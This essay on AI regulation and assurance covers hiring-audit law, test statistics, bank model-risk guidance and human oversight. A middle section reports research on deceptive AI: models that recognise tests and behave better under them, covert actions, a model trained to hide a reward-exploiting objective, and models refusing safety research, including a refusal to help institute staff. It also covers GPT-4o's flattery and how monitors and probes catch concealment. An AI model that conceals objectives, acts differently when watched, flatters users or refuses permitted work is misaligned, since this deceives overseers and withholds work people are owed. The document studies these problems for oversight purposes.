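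In the audits that employers published, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. This may be partly because employers with bad results don't publish them. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit containing ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool.

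An employer's lawyer could easily recommend not publishing the audit result. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the published ratio would be evidence for the plaintiff. Federal enforcement is less of a threat since President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on such statistics, but applicants can still sue.

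Later searches found more audits, though not many. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they knew of up to November 2024, 116 in total, and had extensive difficulty finding them and extracting the numbers. The city has no central register of these public documents. In the law's first months, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, located five companies' results with tips from lawyers and auditors, although Wright and colleagues had already found 14 employers' reports.

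### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials hadn't followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

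The city relied mostly on complaints, and few of these could have reached the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, operators misdirected 75 per cent of them. A complaint is also supposed to give the tool's name and type, which an applicant could not know if the prospective employer never mentioned a tool.

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could at least show how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which no website shows. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the agency to become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. It is unclear whether he will make hiring software a priority.

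### An employment agency in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, argues that audits like New York City's measure the wrong thing. If so, better enforcement wouldn't help much. She examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from 2017 to 2022, at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The agency's analysts search a database of job seekers with a commercial platform called TalentClue, then draw up a shortlist by hand and send it to the employer.

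Women made up 51.5 per cent of the registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal once she separated the vacancies by salary and hours:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
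| Above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77. Candidates over 55 were missing altogether, although people of that age make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Their absence could be an error in the data rather than exclusion.

The data don't show what caused these gaps. They contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and nearly a quarter of the records lack the person's gender. The agency kept no record of the search terms its analysts used, and the vendor didn't disclose how its platform ranks people. Galdón-Clavell presents the gaps as risks to investigate, not as proof of what the software did.

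She is less convincing when she claims that an audit like New York's would have cleared the agency. She bases this on the overall hiring figures, but a New York auditor would calculate the ratio at the stage where the tool screens people, which might have revealed part of the gap. The audit would have ignored age, and there probably wouldn't have been one, because New York's law doesn't cover searches of a CV database for people who haven't applied for a particular job, and in Barcelona the analysts made the choice.

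The audit is still a good reason not to test only the tool. But Galdón-Clavell found the gaps using the same ratio that New York prescribes, and she found more because she could also look at salary, working hours and age.

### Fix the measure or the outcome?

Galdón-Clavell recommends that regulators stop relying on predefined audit procedures and require organisations to evaluate their systems against meaningful outcomes in the setting where people use them. Each organisation would justify its own methods, benchmarks and monitoring. She also wants continuous monitoring, since the gap between men and women on Barcelona's shortlists shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022 without any documented change to the system. A single audit in either year would have been misleading. She works for an auditing firm, which would presumably get more business under such rules, but her argument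 for continuous monitoring is sound.

Her proposal would bring New York closer to the EU, where the provider of a CV sorter chooses its own metric and threshold. But New York's employers already decide whether the law applies to them, and that discretion alone has made compliance impossible to measure. If they could also choose the benchmark, the supermarket could report that its recruiters were satisfied, and the Comptroller's staff would have had no common standard for judging 32 audits.

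That review is the best evidence for a fixed test. The Comptroller's staff found the 17 potential problems by rereading published documents, without needing the software, its training data or the vendor's cooperation. China's test is also easy to run, since an official with access to a chatbot can ask it a thousand questions in an afternoon and have other software sort the answers.

However, a fixed test measures very little. A program that ranked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large sample, but it would be useless to the supermarket and unfair to applicants with relevant experience. A low ratio can also have a lawful explanation, such as a real difference in qualifications for the job. The name-swapping test avoids that problem by comparing identical CVs, but New York City doesn't require it.

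Regulators can combine the two approaches. New York's calculations are a minimum, and auditors may add ratios by salary or ranking position. Few employers will pay for extra tests that can only produce bad news, so the city would have to require them. Wright and colleagues suggest more basic repairs, such as covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result, and publishing every audit in one place in the same format. They would also consider setting a minimum passing ratio. Wider coverage should come first, because a pass mark on its own would give employers another reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

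A regulator can make a fixed test harder to rehearse by keeping some of the questions secret, as China's officials do. But outsiders then can't check whether the officials marked the answers fairly, and a company that fails may not find out what it has to fix.

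## Whether test records show that a provider understands its system

An employer in New York can publish an impact ratio of 0.96 without anyone knowing why its software prefers one applicant to another. Under the EU's high-risk rules the provider keeps a much thicker file, but a thick file can leave the same thing unexplained. Suppose an inspector opens the CV sorter's file in 2028 and finds the signed report on two thousand name-swapped pairs. She may have four questions, each harder to answer than the one before:

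| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the provider run the test? | A dated report, the logs and the version number |
| How did the sorter behave in it? | The scores for all two thousand pairs, including the thirteen failures |
| How will it behave at the supermarket? | Evidence that the test CVs resemble the real ones, and monitoring to confirm it |
| Why does it rank people as it does? | An account of what moves the score, which somebody competent has tried to refute |

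Knowing why a system behaves as it does helps a provider predict its behaviour in cases nobody has tested. Suppose the sorter marks down applicants who list a women's football club because few of the chain's past employees had listed one. A provider that has only test results will learn of this when a football player complains. If it also knows that the sorter compares applicants' hobbies with those of past employees, it can expect the same problem with netball and remove hobbies from the input before anybody applies.

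Auditors tend to receive records they can check. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". A count of test runs is much easier to make auditable than an engineer's understanding of her own model.

### What a clean record proves

A clean record does support a prediction about how a system will behave elsewhere, within limits that a provider can calculate. As with the benchmark of CVs, *n* independent cases without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of tests, which causes trouble for products with many users:

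| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 40,000 job applications | Failures this allows in 100 million chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 | 10,000 |

If a single failure could kill thousands of people, even a failure rate of one in 100 million is too high, and no provider can run 300 million realistic tests for that failure.

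The bound also fails if the provider keeps testing until it gets a clean result. A version with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a thousand cases without a failure. If the provider tries ten equally flawed versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The AI Act's demand for *all* test reports is important because an inspector who sees only the clean report will draw the wrong conclusion.

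The most fragile assumption is that the system will meet the same kinds of case in use as in the test. Suppose the provider runs 3,000 typed CVs without a failure, but 5 per cent of real applicants send a photograph of a printed CV. The overall failure rate is then

0.95 × (rate on typed CVs) + 0.05 × (rate on photographs)

The test puts an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate for typed CVs, but no bound on the rate for photographs. If every photograph failed, the overall rate would be about 5.1 per cent, or about 2,000 applicants a year. Testing another 27,000 typed CVs would barely change this. Testing sixty photographs without a failure would lower the worst case to about 0.35 per cent, with slightly less confidence because this figure combines two bounds. But the provider must first realise that photographs need testing, and it can't learn that from a formula.

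### The update that users liked

OpenAI had plenty of data when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the updated model flattered users. It praised bad ideas, encouraged people's anger and endorsed impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described what had gone wrong. The update had done well on the company's standard evaluations, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

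The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. More test cases wouldn't have helped, and neither would more realistic ones, since the trial already used real people with real questions. OpenAI tentatively blamed a combination of changes that had each looked harmless. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this change may have weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check.

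Somebody who understood how those signals interacted might have predicted the problem, but OpenAI didn't need to look inside the model to catch it. Testing the model on a few hundred conversations in which a user proposes something foolish would probably have been enough, and OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process. The case supports better behavioural evaluation at least as much as deeper understanding. It also suggests that a company should record its testers' unease alongside the scores, because here the unease was better evidence of the problem.

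### What bank regulators used to ask for

US bank regulators once set a more demanding standard. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the statistical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. The guidance became influential beyond banking. The Society of Actuaries (2016) reported that insurers took an interest in it even where it didn't apply to them.

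The text published by the OCC (2011) divides the checking of a model into three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which borrowers will default:

- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with results. If the model predicted that 4 per cent of a group would default and 9 per cent did, the bank has to find out whether this was chance, a missing factor or a wrong assumption.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still suits the bank's customers and products. It includes counting how often loan officers overrule the model, since frequent overrides are a sign that it needs revision.
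- **Evaluation of conceptual soundness** examines why the model should work at all. Reviewers look at the reasons for each variable and assumption, compare alternative theories, and change inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps.

Besides good predictions, the bank therefore needed documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The OCC warned that a model's developer can't be the only source for judging its quality. Reviewers had to provide what the Federal Reserve called "effective challenge", which depends on their incentives and influence as well as their competence.

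An outsider could meet this standard for a model with twenty variables, such as income and missed payments. With a language model, she could read how the developers trained it, what data they used and how it scored, and still not know why it turned down a particular borrower.

The regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three-part structure, but it no longer mentions an outsider's ability to understand a model from its documentation. It says documentation helps with continuity and with tracking problems. It also accepts that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the model. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that ignores the guidance will face no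 supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law.

The regulators dropped their clearest demand for understanding just as banks were adopting models that could hardly meet it. This may have been realistic, since a demand that nobody can satisfy tends to produce long documents that only appear to satisfy it, and a bank with millions of loans soon finds out whether its predictions were right. But because the regulators excluded generative AI, examiners had little basis for assessing the least understood models.

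In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave examiners a framework for banks' use of "super intelligence", now the agency's term for all AI. It covers testing, documentation and auditability. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Examiners may classify a use by its possible consequences, the authority the bank delegates and the degree of human oversight, regardless of the technology's sophistication.

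### The model that hides and the model that lacks

A loan model doesn't try to look good during validation. Some AI models might, and Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build their case on this possibility. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws and codes increasingly call for evidence of very serious safety properties, such as a model having no hidden objectives, meaning goals that it pursues without revealing them.
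2. The evidence that companies offer consists mostly of behavioural tests and documents.
3. A model that hides an objective throughout the tests produces the same record as a model that has no such objective.
4. That record therefore can't verify that the objective is absent.
5. Evidence from inside the model might help, but independent testers rarely have the access to collect it.

They call the result "fragile assurance". A safety claim is fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They call the shortfall in access the "audit gap".

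The third step is the crux, and a little probability shows how far it reaches. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would never reveal it in a test, 3,000 clean tests are equally likely with or without the objective, and the authority should still think 10 per cent. But suppose the model would slip once in a thousand tests on average. The chance of 3,000 clean tests would then be about 5 per cent, and the authority's estimate should fall to

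(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.55 per cent

Clean test results are therefore quite valuable when a model would be clumsy at hiding its objectives, but worthless when it could hide them perfectly. "Cannot verify" is right if it means that testers can't rule out perfect concealment, but too strong if it means that tests provide no evidence about hidden objectives. The dispute is about how well models can recognise tests and conceal things in them, which researchers can study.

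Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural testing sufficient for checking limits on bias and robustness to specified inputs. They also consider it sufficient for showing that a capability is present, since a model that completes a hacking exercise is evidently capable of it. They praise Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, because its claims are mostly of these kinds. By their standard, the name-swapping test is adequate for the sorter. Showing that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability is harder, because it may have underperformed on purpose or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

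Their survey of the law is weaker than their logic. They scored 21 laws, codes and comparison documents, but acknowledge that they checked only four against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also write that California's SB 53 dropped civil penalties, when it allows up to $1 million per violation. The scoring is also hard to follow. They define the gap as the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access that independent testers have. SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act get the same entry for access, behavioural tests plus documents, yet they score SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. To explain the red score, they judge SB 53 by the access its safety claims would need, which is a different measure.

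The first step of the argument also overstates what these laws demand. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, and Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Neither requires proof that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many lawmakers may have chosen documented procedures because nobody could supply such proof. A minister or a customer could then mistake the documents for that proof.

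One objection is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices manage with tests and safety cases, so regulators of AI could too. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which an aircraft or a medical device operates, and that engineers know comparatively well how each can fail. To the objection that access is the real problem, they respond that testers with voluntary access mostly use it to run more behavioural tests. Others propose "AI control", which means designing safeguards that would hold even if the model were hostile. Seth and Sankarapu regard control as a complement, because it limits what a model can do without establishing what the model is like. For an authority worried mainly about damage, though, a safeguard that works against a hostile model may be worth more than a certificate that the model is friendly.

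### Can models tell when somebody is testing them?

Language models can learn to recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Training can produce this ability without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models were given a thousand prompts and transcripts from both and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

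Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models can do so. The researchers trained models not to act covertly against their instructions, and in tests the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear outside testing.

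Test recognition undermines the zero-failure bound. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it completed 3,000 tests without a failure but recognised 80 per cent of them. Only the other 600 are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1. If it recognised them all, there is no bound. The tester can't make this correction without knowing how many tests the model recognised, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

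The UK's AI Security Institute tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and got tasks such as preparing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. Every task offered ways to do the work badly on purpose. A second AI model played the human users and simulated the computer's responses.

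The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. Software flagged a few conversations, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 did often refuse the safety research openly, for example on the grounds that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help institute staff with their own research. Two anecdotes are thin evidence, but they suggest that at least this behaviour carries over into real use.

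To check how realistic the tests were, Souly and colleagues compared them with records of their co-workers using Claude for programming. When the simulated assistant did ordinary programming tasks, the most successful model could pick out the simulation only 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise because their subject matter was unusually sensitive, which better simulation won't change. Souly and colleagues point out that a model doing equally sensitive work in a real company might also suspect a test, in which case its behaviour in the scenario would still be a fair guide to its behaviour at work.

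They also counted how often the models raised the possibility of a test without prompting:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 may have lower figures because it suspected tests less often or because it mentioned its suspicions less often. GPT-5 never mentioned a suspicion, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning, so that zero is nearly meaningless. The model running each test could also go back and try a different approach when the tested model seemed to suspect a test. This makes the conversations more convincing, but counting only the last attempt understates how often the tested model was suspicious.

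Souly and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident it would not be caught. A behavioural record can support little more than a tentative conclusion of this kind.

The problem has probably grown since. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Testers who rely on a model to write down its suspicions will therefore miss more of them.

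### Four teams and a planted objective

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws for it, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing the flaws, then taught it to exploit them and not to admit this when asked. Its answers became slightly odd in dozens of apparently unrelated ways, and it also exploited some flaws that the researchers had described to it but never rewarded it for exploiting.

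The four teams had three days to find the objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights, internal activity and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only chat with the model, much as a member of the public could, and did not find it.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. Only one team lacked both kinds of access, so nobody can separate the value of looking inside the model from the value of searching its training data. The teams also knew that the researchers had planted something. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so if she finds nothing after three days, she can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or she has missed it.

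The auditing game supports the case for access that Casper, Ezell and colleagues made in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They distinguish between seeing only a model's outputs, seeing some of its internals, and having full access to its weights. Full access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks and retrain the model to expose suppressed abilities. They also argue for access to information about the model, such as its training data, code and the developer's own test results, which helps an auditor decide what to test. This information would have been the easiest help to give the game's fourth team. Companies worry about leaks, and Casper and colleagues suggest secure premises and legal agreements to reduce that risk.

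The audit gap argument understates the access that EU regulators now have. Seth and Sankarapu measured access by what outside testers got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand a model's weights when it investigates. The gap is now narrower for a regulator willing to use this power than for a university, provided the regulator employs people who can analyse the weights.

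### Reading the model's internal activity

Ideally, a provider would answer the inspector's "why" with a complete account of the computation, but interpretability researchers have largely stopped expecting one soon. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had found a complete account hard to achieve and now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months.

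Partial readings of a model's internals are already useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. A transcript alone could not have shown that its good behaviour depended partly on suspecting a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker names this work as an influence on their change of direction.

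*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a set of its internal numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the words must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark of models with deliberate faults, automated auditors did better with these descriptions than without them, and could succeed even without the training data that the winning teams in the auditing game had.

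But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A sentence can help the second copy and still mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic now uses readings of internal activity to monitor models in use, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these readings reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

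Simpler tools have a similar limitation. A linear probe is a small classifier used to detect one concept from the model's internal numbers. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million answers the probe would flag about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive. A probe this accurate is good enough to choose conversations for a person to read, but far too weak to certify a model.

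### A trial with fixed thresholds

Seth and Sankarapu want to find out whether internal evidence can meet a regulator's standard. They propose a voluntary trial in which a provider makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the provider would submit three kinds of evidence, each with a minimum that an independent body sets beforehand:

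| Evidence | Minimum |
|---|---|
| A probe that detects the relevant concept inside the model | Scores at least 0.95 on unseen cases, where 0.5 is guessing |
| An experiment that alters the components thought to cause the refusal | Changes the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations |
| A comparison of the model before and after safety training | The internal pattern is stronger afterwards |

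An outside verifier would repeat the work on sealed hardware that keeps the weights secret, within a fixed limit of perhaps one day on one advanced chip, and publish the result even if the evidence failed the check. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The sealed hardware can't yet handle models above about 400 billion parameters, which worry regulators most, and companies may refuse to share the version from before safety training.

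The objection they take most seriously is that such a trial could replace one fragile assurance with another. A probe may track something that merely accompanies a refusal, and a company could train its model to give neat probe results. They reply that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the trial fails, lawmakers should narrow the claims they ask companies to support.

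The argument for the trial concerns objectives that a model conceals, but refusing to help with a weapon is a behaviour that testers can observe. The proposal requires a claim that a verifier can settle on a set of test cases, and "this model has no hidden objective" is not such a claim. From a successful trial, an authority would learn more about why the model refuses, but it would still be unable to verify the hardest claim, that the model has no hidden objective.

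Their least demanding proposal, which requires no new science, is for legal texts to separate claims that tests can support from claims that they can't. The CV sorter's provider could then write that thirteen of two thousand applicants moved more than ten places when their names changed, that it tested no photographed CVs, and that it doesn't know why the thirteen moved. That admission would be more useful to an inspector than another ten thousand passed tests, because she would know which question to ask next.

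## Whether conformity assessment shows that people can oversee the system

A provider that can't explain why its CV sorter moved thirteen applicants may still sell it, partly because the AI Act relies on a person to catch what the tests missed. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system while it is in use, to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. But the provider has to declare that the sorter complies before the supermarket's recruiters start using it.

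### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a button for overruling a ranking, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a recruiter reads every CV near the bottom of the list.

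Article 14 then lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each also depends on the deployer:

| The overseer must be able to | What the provider can supply | What the supermarket has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning that nobody tested photographed CVs | Time to read the warning, and someone to report problems to |
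| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Training material and reminders on the screen | Managers who don't treat every override as a delay |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation that a score of 70 isn't a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well | Training for new recruiters |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override button | Permission to use it without asking a manager |
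| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | A stop button | Enough staff to rank applications by hand |

The clause on automation bias requires little. A recruiter can know that people trust computers too much and still approve whatever the sorter recommends.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each spots 70 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But two people who look at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, which could raise the figure towards 30 per cent. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

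Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, but is free to organise its own resources. The supermarket could therefore ask one recruiter to check four hundred rankings in a morning, unless the instructions set a limit or an authority decides that she lacks the "necessary support". IAPP reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart can show that the recruiter is responsible for checking the rankings, but not whether she has enough time to check them.

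In 2026, the European Union also softened the Act's general duty on staff AI literacy. Companies must now support that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers.

### What an assessor can know before release

The case that conformity assessment leaves a gap runs as follows:

1. Before release, an assessor can examine the sorter's design, its instructions and the provider's tests.
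2. Whether recruiters catch errors also depends on who they are, how many rankings they check and what their managers reward.
3. The supermarket decides these things, and they become visible only when its recruiters use the sorter.
4. A successful assessment can therefore show that the sorter makes oversight possible, but not that recruiters will catch its errors.

An assessor could learn more than this suggests, because the Act's requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" gives grounds to ask for evidence from real users. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training and been told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while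 researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and overrule them correctly.

The checklist is cheap, but a company can satisfy every item on it even if its overseers fail to catch any errors. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Empirical tests give better evidence, but they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, or whether to repeat them after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer.

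The Act lets a provider test a high-risk system in real working conditions before release, in partnership with a future deployer. The sorter's provider could spend a month at the supermarket watching recruiters work at their normal pace. It would learn a good deal about that supermarket but much less about the next customer, which might give each recruiter twice as many CVs.

A defender of the Act could reply that usability testing, the deployer's duties and monitoring together fill the gap. Usability tests reveal bad design, such as an override button nobody can find. But volunteers who have plenty of time and know they are being watched will probably do better than a tired recruiter. The deployer's duties concern the overseer's qualifications and support, not her results, and nobody has to check them before the supermarket starts using the sorter.

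Monitoring ought to help most, but the usual data are ambiguous. If recruiters overrule 1 per cent of rankings, the sorter may be excellent or the recruiters may be clicking "approve" without reading. The log looks the same whether a recruiter misses an error or approves a correct ranking, so only someone who knows the right answer can tell the two apart. The Act gives providers and deployers several opportunities to measure oversight, but it doesn't clearly oblige either of them to count missed errors.

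### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested overseers on a task much like the recruiter's. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent doing a job, and decided how much money to return to a lender, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers then trained programs to predict how well each applicant had done. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, while a "fair" version left them out. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

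Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made twelve choices, each between two applicants. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw the fair program's recommendations and 477 saw the generic program's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate. They paid each participant according to how well one of the applicants that participant chose had performed.

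The professionals followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The programs still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory program favoured men and also disadvantaged Italians. With the fair program, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

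The Act warns overseers about trusting a system too much, but these professionals often overruled the programs. Gaudeul and colleagues found that this was partly because they preferred certain types of applicant. A recruiter who can override a system's ranking can therefore introduce bias as well as correct it.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the researchers paid people to pick good performers, not to prevent discrimination. The generic hiring program was also more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' checks, at 91 against 85 per cent, so following it was a sensible way to earn money. Professionals with instructions and a reward for spotting discrimination might have done better. But a supermarket also rewards recruiters mainly for filling jobs. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness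 and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Both findings support the claim that oversight depends on the employer as well as the software.

### When people help and when they don't

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, are differences in standard deviations, which puts tasks with different scores on a common scale:

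| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

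In one set of experiments, an AI model identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people alone with 55 per cent, but people who saw the model's answers reached only 69 per cent. On classifying bird pictures, the model again scored 73 per cent, people alone scored 81, and the two together scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

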